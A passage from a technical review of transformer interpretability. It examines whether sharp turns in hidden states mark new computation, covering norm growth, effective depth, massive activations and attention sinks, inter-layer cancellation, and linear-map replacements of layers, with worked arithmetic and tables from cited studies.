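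In almost all the models, the last layers lowered the total probability of family words and spread the prediction over more tokens. In Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of Phi-4 trained to reason, accuracy on ten-hop stories reached 50% at intermediate layers and fell to 10% by the last layer. Curth and colleagues think accuracy fell partly because the model is designed for a different prompt format. The spreading might make the model's confidence more accurate, but these layers are an exception to iterative inference if that means a steadily improving answer.

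Additional training on the family stories produced clearer differences. When the researchers updated all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models, correct answers to longer stories appeared at later layers, especially in the larger models. The cosine between the update and the hidden state was also much lower for longer stories in almost all the models. The researchers interpret this as more new computation, though the cosine alone can't establish that. When they made limited changes to only the attention weights, the models still used more layers to combine information in longer stories, but answers appeared at similar depths for all lengths.

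The fully retrained models could no longer model ordinary text and did worse on stories longer than the ones they were trained on. The models with limited changes handled the longer stories well, and most of the larger ones kept their general language ability. Curth and colleagues suggest that the need to model all kinds of text limits how many layers can be used for any one reasoning task.

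## Jumps caused by vector size, special tokens and averaging

A jump can also have causes largely unrelated to what the layer computes. The larger a hidden state's norm, the less a given update changes its direction. The first token of a text often develops values hundreds of times larger than those of other tokens, so it can dominate an average over the whole text. Averaging can also hide jumps in individual tokens. On this view, a jump is weak evidence of new computation until researchers have ruled these causes out.

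### Equal updates and shrinking turns

Ignoring the embedding, suppose each layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to all earlier updates. After *n* layers the state has length √*n*, by Pythagoras, so the next update turns it by an angle θ with tan θ = 1/√*n*.

| Updates so far | Length of the state | Turn at the next layer | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45° | 0.146 |
| 4 | 2 | 26.6° | 0.053 |
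| 25 | 5 | 11.3° | 0.010 |

Displacement falls by a factor of 15 even though every layer adds the same amount. Large turns early in a model are therefore poor evidence that the early layers contribute more. We should compare each layer's turn with the turn expected at its depth. A 45° turn is ordinary at the second layer, but at the 26th it would take a perpendicular update five times as long as the others.

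Hidden states in real models often grow faster than this. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports that the length of the hidden state in GPT2-XL increases by about 4.5% per layer on average, and that other models also show exponential growth. If perpendicular updates caused all of the growth in GPT2-XL, each update would be 30% as long as the state and would turn it by about 17° at every depth, so the profile would be flat instead of falling.

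The post's favoured explanation is that normalization makes it hard for a model to cancel old features but easy to overshadow them with slightly larger new ones. If vector size grows 4.5% per layer, a feature of fixed strength would have only about a quarter of its original relative strength after 30 layers. Smooth growth can't produce a sudden jump, but it affects how large any update looks.

### Effective depth

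Gahtan and colleagues examined the effect of accumulation on whole models. Their measure, effective depth, summarizes how similar the states at different layers are. If ρ(*k*) is the average CKA between layers that are *k* apart, the effective depth of a model with *L* layers is

$$D=\frac{L}{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{L}\right)\rho(k)}.$$

If no two layers have anything in common, every ρ(*k*) is 0 and *D* equals *L*. If all layers have the same representation up to rotation and scale, *D* is 1.

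As a reference, Gahtan and colleagues use their idealized model of uncorrelated updates, in which the CKA between layer *i* and a later layer *j* is *i*/*j*. The weights in the formula make every pair of layers count equally, so the denominator is

$$1+\frac{2}{L}\sum_{i<j}\frac{i}{j}.$$

For a given *j*, the fractions 1/*j*, 2/*j*, …, (*j* − 1)/*j* add up to (*j* − 1)/2. Adding these results for every *j* up to *L* gives *L*(*L* − 1)/4. The denominator is therefore (*L* + 1)/2, and

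$$D=\frac{2L}{L+1}.$$

This is always below 2. A 32-layer model in which every update is unrelated to all earlier ones would have an effective depth of only 1.94, so a low value does not mean that most layers do nothing.

Sixteen models were tested, with hidden states averaged over the tokens of each passage. In fifteen of them, effective depth was 21% to 44% below the reference. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had an effective depth of 1.47. The exception was Gemma 3 12B, at 2.30 against a reference of 1.96.

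To find out why most models fell below the reference, they made it more realistic. They first gave the updates their measured sizes, then added the embedding, which persists through all the layers. All sixteen models fell below both versions. When they also included the measured similarity between updates, the reference dropped below the real value in every model. They conclude that the shortfall comes mainly from correlated updates. But Llama 3.1 8B exceeds this last reference by 40% and Gemma 3 12B by 89%, so sizes and average similarities alone don't describe the real states well.

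"Correlated" here only means similar under CKA, a measure that ignores rotation. CKA counts two layers' updates as similar if they distinguish the same passages from one another, even if the updates are perpendicular. If every layer wrote the same information in new directions, perpendicular to all earlier ones, the effective depth would still be 1. The result is therefore compatible with other researchers' finding that updates are nearly perpendicular.

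The *D*/*L* values of models with random weights differed from those of the trained models by at most 0.018. Gahtan and colleagues infer that the architecture and initialization largely set the scale of *D*/*L*. But dividing by *L* makes differences look small. In the 24-layer Qwen3.5 2B, the trained and random values of 0.045 and 0.063 correspond to effective depths of 1.08 and 1.51, a considerable gap given that effective depth starts at 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, the trained value was higher than the random one. Effective depth combines all pairs of layers into one number, so it can't locate a jump.

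### How one layer creates an extreme value

Massive activations are a more direct cause of jumps. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) cites a common definition of them as values above 100 that are also at least 1,000 times the median in their layer. Smaller models show the same pattern at lower values.

These values usually occur on attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Each head's attention weights add up to one, so the weight must go somewhere even when no token is relevant. It often goes to the first token, the only one that every token can attend to.

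Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. The affected token has values of ordinary size until one or two early sublayers add extreme values to a few coordinates. The residual stream carries these forward until, near the end of the model, one or a few sublayers cancel them by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, the MLP of layer 2 creates the extreme values and the MLP of layer 31 removes them. In Llama 3 8B, the last layer's MLP removes them.

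MLPs in these models can do this because they are gated: they multiply two values computed from the same input. If both values are proportional to the input's strength in some direction, doubling that strength quadruples the output. Sun and colleagues found that nearly the same direction triggers all the affected coordinates. The first token reliably lines up with that direction because it can attend only to itself, so an early attention sublayer applies the same linear map to it in every text. In the seven models they tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

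In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the trigger for massive activations to a single coordinate of the MLP's normalized input. For one random text in Llama 3.2 1B, the first token had a value of 8.8 in coordinate 894, and all its other values were below 2 in magnitude. When the researchers fed the MLP random numbers instead, it produced massive activations if they moved the largest number to coordinate 894, but not if they moved it to either of two other coordinates.

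Sun and colleagues' explanation assumes that the gate is almost linear for these tokens. Mao and colleagues dispute this assumption, which they found to be approximately true in only one of their six models. Both accounts still describe an MLP that strongly amplifies a narrow signal.

The normalization step can contribute too. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines Qwen3-4B, where massive activations appear at layer 7. The learned scales in the normalization step before that layer's MLP amplify the first token much more than other tokens, and the MLP then amplifies it further. After layer 7, the first token's state points in nearly the same direction across the middle layers and across different texts.

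Suppose the first token's state has length 10, and a layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 1,000. The state turns by 89.4°. If a late layer subtracts the same vector, the state turns back by 89.4°. The profile has two jumps of nearly a right angle, although the original content never changed. Between these jumps, a perpendicular update of length 3 turns the state by less than 0.2°, whereas it would have turned the original state by 17°.

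*OrthoRank* found this contrast in Mistral-7B. After layer 2, the first token's normalized state hardly changed direction, while a later token's changed more. Removing massive activations could therefore contribute to a last-layer jump in any average that includes the first token. It can't explain all such jumps, because the states of ordinary tokens in Pythia-410M also change direction sharply at the last layer.

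### One token in a hundred

In Llama 3.1 8B, Gahtan and colleagues found that the length of the first token's vector peaks at layer 2, at 310 times that of other tokens. If a text has 100 tokens, all with vectors of length 1, and a layer adds a vector of length 310 in a new direction to the first token and leaves the other 99 unchanged, the average length rises from 1 to about 4.1.

The average of the hidden states changes even more. If the states all pointed the same way before the addition, their sum had length 100, and adding a vector of length 310 turns the average by 72°. If they were perpendicular to one another, their sum had length 10, and the average turns by 88°. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the same addition would turn the average by 17° if the states pointed the same way and by 84° if they were perpendicular.

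Measuring how far each token's vector turns and then averaging the angles is much safer than averaging the vectors first, which may show a jump that almost no token made. If 99 tokens turn by 10° and the first turns by 90°, the average angle is 10.8°.

Measures of dimensionality have the same weakness. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) prove that one very long state forces the whole set to look compressed. Let *M* be the squared length of the first token's state, *R* the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths, and α the share of *R* that lies along the first token's direction. The total squared length along this direction is *M* + α*R*, and the strongest direction in the set must account for at least that much. Its share is therefore at least

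$$\frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}.$$

In the example with 100 tokens, *M* is about 96,100 and *R* is 99, so a single direction accounts for at least 99.9% of the total, whatever the other tokens represent.

Removing the first layer's MLP output from only the first token in Llama 3 8B confirmed the cause. The entropy, which measures how evenly the states spread over different directions, then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02 bits. The apparent compression of a whole text therefore came largely from one update to one token. Some other models needed more than one removal because they build up massive activations in several stages.

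Gahtan and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the first token. In one control, they scaled each token's state to length 1 before averaging. In another, they used only the second token. In a third, they kept the average but removed the direction in which passages varied most. The table shows how far each model falls below the reference value of 2*L*/(*L* + 1). A negative number means the model is above it.

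| Model | First token's peak length relative to other tokens | Ordinary average | States scaled to length 1 | Second token only | Main direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 310× | 24% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11× | −17% | 34% | 42% | 31% |
| Pythia-410M | 42× | 24% | 38% | 9% | 34% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.5× | 41% | 41% | 35% | 36% |

Gemma 3 12B was the only model above the reference, and each control moved it well below. Llama 3.1 8B had looked more like the Pythia models, but after scaling the states, it was about as far below the reference as OLMo 2 7B, whose first token's vector is never much longer than the others. The size of the spike doesn't predict how much it distorts the result, since a ratio of 11 changed Gemma's result more than a ratio of 310 changed Llama's.

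Scaling the states isolates the effect of vector length better than using the second token alone. The second-token test removes the first token, but it also replaces a whole passage with a token that has almost no context, which may be why it changed the Pythia result in the opposite direction.

### Jumps that averaging hides

Averages can also make abrupt changes look gradual. Suppose each token's vector turns by 5° at every layer except one, where it turns by 60°, and these large turns are spread evenly over layers 11 to 30. At each of those layers, one token in twenty makes its large turn, so the average turn is (19 × 5° + 60°)/20 = 7.75°. The average rises slightly at layer 11 and stays flat through layer 30, even though every token makes one turn twelve times its usual size.

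Researchers can find such jumps by lining up the tokens' profiles at each token's largest turn before averaging. However, this procedure creates a peak even in random data. For example, the largest of 20 independent, normally distributed values is on average almost two standard deviations above their mean. To indicate a real jump, the peak would have to be higher than the one the same procedure produces when the turns vary only randomly.

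### A late drop in length in Gemma 2 27B

Leaving out the first token does not remove every effect of vector length. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated, on Gemma 2 27B, part of a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, Hollowell averaged the model's hidden states over stories about that emotion, starting at the 50th token of each story, and then subtracted the average over all emotions.

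Across the model's 46 layers, numbered from 0 to 45, the average length of the hidden state rose from about 940 to 42,900, with one large drop from 29,200 at layer 42 to 25,100 at layer 43. The pattern of similarities between emotions began to change around the same depth. Its similarity to the pattern at layer 31 was 0.998 over layers 35 to 40 but averaged 0.949 over the last five layers. Yet each emotion's nearest neighbours were mostly the same at layer 43 as at layer 31. Hollowell concludes that the late change concerns length and the form of the output, and does not reorganize the emotions by meaning.

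The stable neighbours support that conclusion, but the drop in length is unlikely to explain the whole change. The similarities had started to shift at layer 41, before the drop, and they depend on angles, which don't change when only the length does. Hollowell attributes the drop to Gemma's final normalization, but that step comes after layer 45 and can't directly shorten the state at layer 43. Training may have adapted the late layers to that normalization.

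The growth after the drop could matter more for a profile of turns. Between layers 43 and 45, the average length rises by 71%. If perpendicular updates caused all of that growth, they would turn a state of average length by 54° over the two layers. If the updates mostly lengthened the state along its existing direction, it would turn much less. We can't tell from the lengths alone which of these happened.

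### Why extreme values are more than an artifact

Massive activations distort averages, but models learn to produce them. Gahtan and colleagues found that in untrained copies of Gemma 3 4B, the first token's vector was no larger than the other tokens' vectors. The MLP that Mao and colleagues tested with random numbers also responded to one particular coordinate, which it must have learned to do.

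Chance during training largely determines which coordinate carries the extreme value. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410M trained from different random starting points and found that no coordinate was among the three largest in more than one version. In the version they followed most closely, the three largest had settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

The size depends on training settings, especially weight decay, which continually shrinks a model's weights. When the researchers continued training a small model from near the peak, typical activations shrank with weight decay and kept growing without it. They point out that normalization keeps most of a state's length from affecting the next layer, but a longer state still receives smaller gradients, the signals used to adjust the weights during training. The size may therefore affect how the model learns more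 than what it computes on a given text.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that massive activations also organize computation. In their account, early layers mix information between tokens until massive activations appear. In the middle layers, many heads attend to the first token. Its value vector is close to zero, so these heads add almost nothing and mixing slows. The late layers then equalize the lengths of the token vectors and refine the prediction. In Llama 3 8B, the intervention that removed the compression also removed the attention sinks, which is good evidence that later heads in that model rely on the massive activation.

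In each model, massive activations appeared at the same layer regardless of the text, such as layer 5 in Pythia-410M. Because the timing is fixed, such a jump may show when a model changes how its tokens exchange information, but not when it computes a particular answer.

Attention sinks can also exist without the extreme values. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with one change at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

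| Design | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization after each sublayer | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Normalization replaced by a function of each coordinate | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |
| MLPs replaced by single linear layers | 688 | 58.9% | 12.5 |

Extra normalization cut the largest activation by 86% with little effect on attention sinks or prediction quality. Without weight decay, the activations tripled while sinks became less common. In the model with linear layers, the extreme values built up over several layers instead of appearing in one step. The size and abruptness of this jump therefore depend heavily on the model's design, and neither is necessary for sinks to form.

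It is also unclear whether a massive activation counts as new computation. It meets one condition for that, because later attention heads use it. But in Llama 3.2 1B, the first token already stood out in coordinate 894 before the MLP acted, so the MLP may only have strengthened that signal and copied it to other coordinates.

Other patterns remain after researchers control for vector length and special tokens. When Gahtan and colleagues gave every token vector the same length, all sixteen models they studied had an effective depth below the reference. In Gemma 2 27B, the similarities between emotions changed sharply at layers 22 to 26. The averages left out the first 49 tokens of every story, so massive activations on the first token can't explain that change.

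## Whether an orthogonal update carries new content

A layer can make an update that is mostly orthogonal to a token's hidden state without adding content that is new to the model. This happens when the layer copies, moves or cancels content, or restores content that an earlier layer erased. Oh and colleagues hoped that layers would add something new when they trained with only the orthogonal component, but a mostly orthogonal update doesn't prove that a layer did so, even if the jump remains after researchers control for vector length and special tokens.

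### Copied content

If an attention head copies "Paris" from an earlier token to "is", whose state is (3, 4, 0), it might add (0, 0, 2). This update is orthogonal to the state. If no earlier state of "is" had a component in that direction, the update also lies outside the span of those states, so the stricter test doesn't identify it as a copy either.

He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, separated what attention brings from other tokens from what it takes from the token itself. Before the projection back to *d* numbers, attention's output for token *t* is

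$$o_t=A_{tt}v_t+\sum_{s<t}A_{ts}v_s,$$

where $v_s$ is the value vector of token *s* and $A_{ts}$ is the attention weight. They split the sum over other tokens into a part along the token's own value vector $v_t$ and a part orthogonal to it, then rescaled each part in every layer of Qwen3-1.7B. Removing the parallel part changed perplexity by less than one point. Removing the orthogonal part raised it by tens of thousands.

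He et al. conclude that orthogonal directions steer meaning. The model clearly can't function without them, but the orthogonal part of a layer's update includes most of what attention gathers from other tokens, even content it only copies. The damage from removing that part shows that later layers need this content, but it doesn't show that the layer computed it.

### Relocated content

In the earlier example of relocation, (3, 4, 0) became (0, 4, 3). The update is (−3, 0, 3), and 82% of its squared length is orthogonal to the old state. Procrustes alignment would detect such a move if every token made it.

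Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, found signs of relocation in Mistral 7B. Near the middle of its 32 layers, the logit lens's top token matched the full model's prediction 5.5% of the time. A copy of the model's output step trained for that depth matched it 30.2% of the time. Four layers from the end, the same training raised agreement from 33.7% to 49.4%. Salfati infers that the middle layers already hold information about the prediction in a form that the final output step can't read. Some of the improvement may come from learning common word pairs, but the gap between the logit lens and the trained copy is smaller in the later layer, which is what we would expect if later layers move content into the directions that the unembedding matrix uses.

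He also fitted a linear map that predicts each layer's update from the token's own hidden state. For the last layer, the map explained 93% of the update's squared length. Replacing the whole layer with this map raised perplexity by 1.71, less than the 3.05 increase from skipping only that layer's MLP.

A good linear fit is evidence against new computation, at least by the probe test. If the next state is *Bh* for a fixed matrix *B*, anything a linear probe can read from *Bh*, another linear probe could have read from *h*. Mistral's last layer therefore seems mostly to move and reweight content, even if its update is large and orthogonal. The unexplained 7% could still include something new, since an error with 7% of the squared length is 26% as long as the update.

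A poor fit is harder to interpret. The map explained only 17% of the first layer's update, which Salfati attributes to nonlinear construction of features. But the map receives only the token's own state, so it can't predict what attention copies from other tokens, and this copying alone could cause a poor fit.

### Cancelled additions

An update that removes content can also be mostly orthogonal to the hidden state. Suppose a layer adds a vector 30% as long as the hidden state and perpendicular to it, and a later layer subtracts exactly that vector. Measured by squared length, 92% of the subtraction is orthogonal to the state at that point, although it adds no new content.

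Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, traced a case of this in GELU-4L, a four-layer model. To measure how much of an output *b* remains in a later hidden state *h*, they used the projection ratio

$$\frac{h\cdot b}{\|b\|^2},$$

which is 1 if *b* is fully present and 0 if it is gone. On 300 text samples, the output of one head in the first layer stayed almost intact through the second layer. Six of the eight heads in the third layer then wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed 91% of it.

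To check that these heads were responding to the earlier output, the researchers hid it from the heads' value vectors. The projection ratio after the third layer's attention was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so most of the removal depended on what the first head had written. The span test could easily miss such a deletion because the span of earlier states is built from whole layer updates. One head's output is only part of an update, so subtracting it can produce a vector outside the span.

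Looking only at what a head adds can also mislead readers about what the head does. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", multiplying the first head's output by the unembedding matrix suggested that the head favoured "bottom" over "top". It appeared to favour "bottom" just as strongly when the researchers fed it unrelated text. The study covers one head in one small model, so it shows that cancellation happens but not that it is common.

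*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) suggests something similar in a small model trained to predict the next vector in a sequence. Heads in the lowest layer seem to overshoot the target, and heads two layers up write in the opposite direction, which the paper hypothesizes is a correction. Heads in the layer between write at right angles to the directions used to read the prediction, so their direct effect on it is hard to see.

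### Corrections between neighbouring layers

Cancellation seems to be common, since Patrawala and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) reported corrections between neighbouring layers in five of seven model families.

The cosines between neighbouring updates form two groups, one centred near −0.2 and a smaller one near +0.1, so the negative group is a distinct pattern rather than the tail of a single distribution. Real updates fill their space unevenly, so Patrawala and colleagues also compared updates drawn independently from the two layers. A typical correction was still about three standard deviations from the value expected under this baseline.

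Input normalization doesn't seem necessary for these corrections, which persist in OLMo 2, where only each sublayer's output is normalized. They are at least as strong in Gemma 2, which normalizes both input and output. Input normalization could still encourage them, because it removes information about the hidden state's length from each sublayer's input, so a model might learn to add too much and then correct it. The MLPs appear to make most of the corrections. Their outputs oppose both the previous MLP's output and the preceding attention output, whereas attention outputs in different layers tend to point in similar directions.

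To find out which parts of an update the next layer cancels, the researchers used the layer's Jacobian *J*, a matrix that describes how its update *b* responds to a small change δ in its input:

$$b(h+\delta)\approx b(h)+J\delta.$$

They averaged *J* with its transpose and found the eigenvectors of the result. An eigenvalue of −1 means the layer's response along that direction cancels the change completely, 0 means the layer leaves the change alone, and 0.5 means it adds half as much again. For each of 50 pairs of neighbouring layers that showed the correction, they examined the 50 directions in which the earlier update was strongest. The eigenvalues clustered near −1 and 0.5 in these pairs, but near 0 in 50 pairs without the correction.

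The next layer seems to remove some directions of the update entirely and strengthen others, instead of weakening all of them evenly. The evidence covers only part of each update, since the fifty directions held little more than 15% of its squared length.

These corrections make it misleading to count orthogonal updates as lasting additions. Suppose twenty layers each add a vector of length 1, each update has a cosine of −0.2 with the next, and all other pairs are perpendicular. The squared length of the sum is

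$$20-2\times19\times0.2=12.4,$$

compared with 20 if none of the updates opposed each other. More than a third has been cancelled. Yet the last update has a cosine of only −0.06 with the hidden state it is added to, so it looks 99.7% orthogonal. In real models, similarities between more distant updates would offset some of the cancellation. To count lasting additions, researchers need to check what remains several layers later, for instance with the projection ratio.

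A short-lived addition may still matter, because the next layer can use it before removing it. Removing content can also produce a new result, so even a pure deletion doesn't rule out new computation. Patrawala and colleagues give the example of "202" at the end of "1,808,202". One layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million" as candidates, and the next might use the earlier digits to remove the two that don't fit. The second layer would have determined the number's scale without adding a direction. Patrawala and colleagues did not test this explanation.

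### Erased content that returns

If one layer removes the "Paris" component from a token's state and a later layer restores it, the restoring update is orthogonal to the current state but can still lie within the span of the token's earlier states. In the worked example, an update was 80% orthogonal but added nothing outside that span.

Patrawala and colleagues removed a layer's update before the next layer received it. The next layer's update normally opposed the missing one, but now it had a positive cosine similarity with it, especially in the early layers, and so partly restored what had been removed. Such a restoration could look like a new direction when measured against the state the layer received, even though the previous layer had already produced the content.

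The researchers point out that this puts the model in a state it would not normally reach, and that the restoration may come from a separate repair mechanism. The experiment therefore shows that layers can restore missing content, but not how often content disappears and returns in an ordinary run.

### Thresholds along existing directions

A change can also lead to new computation without adding a direction. Suppose an MLP neuron in the next layer adds "Paris" only if "France" makes up more than 0.85 of the normalized state. In (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, "France" makes up 4/5 = 0.8, so the neuron stays off. If a layer adds (0, 4, 0), the state becomes (3, 8, 0), "France" rises to 0.94, and the neuron switches on. The first layer only reweighted an existing feature, so a jump there would show the change that triggered the new computation, which happens one layer later.

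Here the change is along one feature's direction, not the whole state's. Doubling the whole state to (6, 8, 0) would leave "France" at 0.8. A purely parallel update can therefore affect later layers only indirectly, by changing how far later updates turn the state. This indirect effect can be large. When He and colleagues rescaled only the parallel part of every MLP's output in Qwen3-1.7B, predictions quickly got worse once the scaling factor went below 0 or above 1.

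Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found threshold-like behaviour in real models. They took two prompts whose last tokens had states *A* and *B* after the first layer, replaced the state with

$$A+\alpha(B-A),$$

and raised α from 0 to 1 in small equal steps. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". In Qwen2-0.5B, the output hardly changed near either end and shifted abruptly in between, even though every step moved the state by the same amount. For prompts with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate.

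Models with random weights did not have these abrupt shifts. In tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the shifts became sharper with training and with model size. Gemma was an exception among the model families examined. The experiment shows that the size of a geometric change can be a poor guide to its effect. It doesn't establish that ordinary reweighting crosses such thresholds, because the intermediate states are artificial and the line from *A* to *B* mixes many features.

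### Predicting a layer's output from one token at a time

Yoo uses his token-by-token maps to split the next hidden state into two parts,

$$h_\ell=T(h_{\ell-1})+r,$$

where *T* is a map that uses only the token's own state and *r* is the remainder. His procedure for the main results is:

1. Sample eight token positions from each of 2,000 training texts and 500 test texts from Wikipedia, and record the hidden states before and after each layer.
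2. For a chosen token, find the 64 tokens whose states before the layer have the highest cosine with its own.
3. Find the matrix that best predicts those neighbours' next states from their current ones, by minimizing the sum of squared errors.
4. Limit the matrix to rank 64, which means its outputs span at most 64 dimensions, and apply it to the chosen token.
5. Put the prediction in place of the real next state, run the remaining layers, and measure the KL divergence, a measure of how much the next-token probabilities have changed.

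For seven small models, Yoo then calculated the rank correlation between the relative size of the prediction error and the change in output:

| Model | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.84 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.88 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.61 |
| Mamba-370M | 0.87 |
| DistilGPT2 | 0.32 |

The paper's abstract mentions correlations of up to about 0.95 in larger models, but the smallest Pythia model has the highest average. DistilGPT2 is about the same size and has by far the lowest correlation, so size doesn't explain the differences.

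Yoo also replaced the linear maps with small MLPs, which likewise use one token at a time, and grouped the results by the size of the error:

| Error group | Relative error: linear / MLP | KL divergence: linear / MLP | Rank correlation: linear / MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.18 / 0.26 | 0.0006 / 0.0013 | 0.80 / 0.62 |
| Middle | 0.43 / 0.46 | 0.0027 / 0.0019 | 0.59 / 0.56 |
| High | 0.62 / 0.57 | 0.0075 / 0.0025 | 0.06 / 0.53 |
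| Overall | 0.41 / 0.43 | 0.0036 / 0.0019 | 0.82 / 0.73 |

He concludes that most of a layer's update re-expresses existing content, while the computation that matters for the output is concentrated in the remainder.

### Near-perfect alignment and large errors

Yoo reports that the real and predicted updates point in almost the same direction (cosine close to 1), but that many remainders are more than 60° away from the predicted update. These findings are hard to reconcile with a mean relative error of 0.41.

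If the remainder is perpendicular to the predicted update, the angle φ between the real and predicted updates satisfies

$$\tan\varphi=\frac{\|r\|}{\|T(h_{\ell-1})-h_{\ell-1}\|}.$$

The cosine can be close to 1 only if the remainder is short compared with the update, but the relative error compares the remainder with the whole next state. With a relative error of 0.41, a cosine of 0.99 would require an update nearly three times as long as the next state. Hidden states in the middle layers of Pythia-410M turn by about 26°, and a perpendicular update that turns them that far is only 0.44 times as long as the next state, barely more than the average error.

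A typical middle layer therefore can't have both near-perfect alignment and an average error. The alignment could come from layers with very large updates, such as the first, or from tokens with much smaller errors than average. Yoo reports the alignment figures without specifying the model or layer, so the source of the alignment remains unclear.

The fitting method can also put old content in the remainder. The states have at least 512 dimensions, but the map's output has at most 64. Suppose a layer left every state unchanged. The standard least-squares solution would then project the token's state onto the span of its 64 neighbours, and everything specific to that token would end up in the remainder. Replacing the real state with the prediction would delete that content and could change the output, even though the layer had computed nothing. Salfati avoids this problem by fitting the update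 instead of the next state.

### Whether the important computation lies in the remainder

The remainder also depends on which maps we allow. In the high-error group, switching from linear maps to MLPs reduced the error only from 0.62 to 0.57 but cut the KL divergence by two thirds. So the MLPs could use the token's own state to predict at least some of what the linear maps missed and the output depended on. Yoo acknowledges this and describes the remainder as a probe whose meaning depends on the chosen maps, not as a fixed part of the model.

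A map that works on single tokens can perform new computation, as a transformer's MLP sublayers do. If attention has already brought "May" and "four months" to the last token, an MLP can work out "September" without more information from other tokens. A sufficiently flexible map would predict this result, and Yoo's method would count it as re-expression. Conversely, a plain copy of "Paris" from another token could end up in the remainder. The split between map and remainder therefore separates predictable from unpredictable changes more than it separates old from new content.

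The correlation with output change also needs a control for error size, since larger errors usually change the output more. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) reports the effect of perturbing hidden states at one layer of GPT-2 Small by different amounts. On average, small perturbations hardly changed the output, and the change grew as the perturbations got larger.

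Lee and Heimersheim also show how much the choice of control matters. Earlier research had found that errors made by sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few learned features, changed the output far more than random disturbances of the same length. When they instead used differences between pairs of realistic hidden states as the baseline, most of the gap disappeared, although the result varied by layer. Comparing Yoo's remainders with disturbances of this kind would test whether the remainders have an unusually large effect for their size.

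Some evidence favours Yoo, because the size of a disturbance doesn't determine its effect by itself. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports that a disturbance to an MLP's output can have up to a thousand times more effect in one direction than in another, and that the length of a random disturbance predicts its effect only weakly. In Qwen3-0.6B, He and colleagues found that removing the parallel part of what attention brings from other tokens changed attention's output by 49% of its length. Removing the part of attention's output along the hidden state changed it by only 25%, but did more damage to accuracy in the larger Qwen3 models they tested. Correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 might therefore be higher than size alone would produce. But within Yoo's high-error group, where the remainders were largest, the correlation between their size and their effect fell to 0.06 for linear maps.

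The changes in output were also small. An average KL divergence of 0.0036 is roughly equivalent to a 50% prediction becoming 54%. If the remainder held most of the important computation, removing it should change the output more than that, although averaging over tokens may hide larger effects. KL divergence also counts any change, including an improvement. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an autoencoder whose reconstructions moved the output further from the original model's, partly because they gave the correct next token a higher probability.

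There is better support for the weaker claim that a small part of a hidden state can matter a great deal. Salfati kept only the 256 directions, out of 768, in which GPT-2's hidden states varied most. This retained about 99.9% of the variance, but perplexity rose from 47 to 145. Extreme values on the first token may account for much of that variance, so the small remainder could include most of what distinguishes ordinary tokens from one another.

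When Salfati replaced five layers in sequence with linear maps, small errors accumulated and each replacement changed the inputs for which he had fitted the next map. As a result, perplexity rose by 151. By contrast, *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that in some models that make predictions from tables of data, a single linear map with an offset, applied to each item separately, replaced 52–70% of the layers. The average loss was at most 0.004 on AUROC, a measure of classification quality on which a perfect score is 1. Researchers therefore have to test how much the remainder matters in each kind of model.

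## Whether concepts and features begin at the jumps

If a jump marks new computation, features missing from earlier hidden states should appear at that layer, whereas if it marks reweighting, the same features should continue across the jump with different strengths. To trace features through the layers, some researchers choose a concept in advance, such as urgency, and estimate its direction at every layer. Others train a tool that finds thousands of features at each layer, then match them between layers.

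### Estimating a concept's direction

To estimate a direction for urgency, researchers collect sentences that express it and similar sentences that don't, and record one hidden state per sentence at each layer. They then subtract the average state of one group from that of the other:

$$m_\ell=\bar h_\ell^{+}-\bar h_\ell^{-},\qquad c_\ell=\frac{m_\ell}{\|m_\ell\|}.$$

The subtraction cancels content that both groups share, so the concept direction $c_\ell$ should point along whatever distinguishes them. If this difference of means is long compared with the spread within each group, the layer separates the two groups well.

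Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, measured this separation at every layer for seven concepts in 35 models. It often peaked at more than one layer, as in Pythia-1.4B, where the separation for temporal order peaked at layers 4 and 12. Henry divides the network at the low points between peaks and calls each segment a concept allocation zone. Concepts averaged about 2.2 zones per model.

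Every layer belongs to a zone, although the name suggests a special region where the model builds the concept. In GPT-2 XL, a single zone for causation covers all 48 layers. Henry uses the zones to describe depth and does not claim that they show where the computation happens. He had predicted that removing a concept's direction would have the most effect in the middle of a zone, but the experiments didn't support this.

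### How far the direction turns

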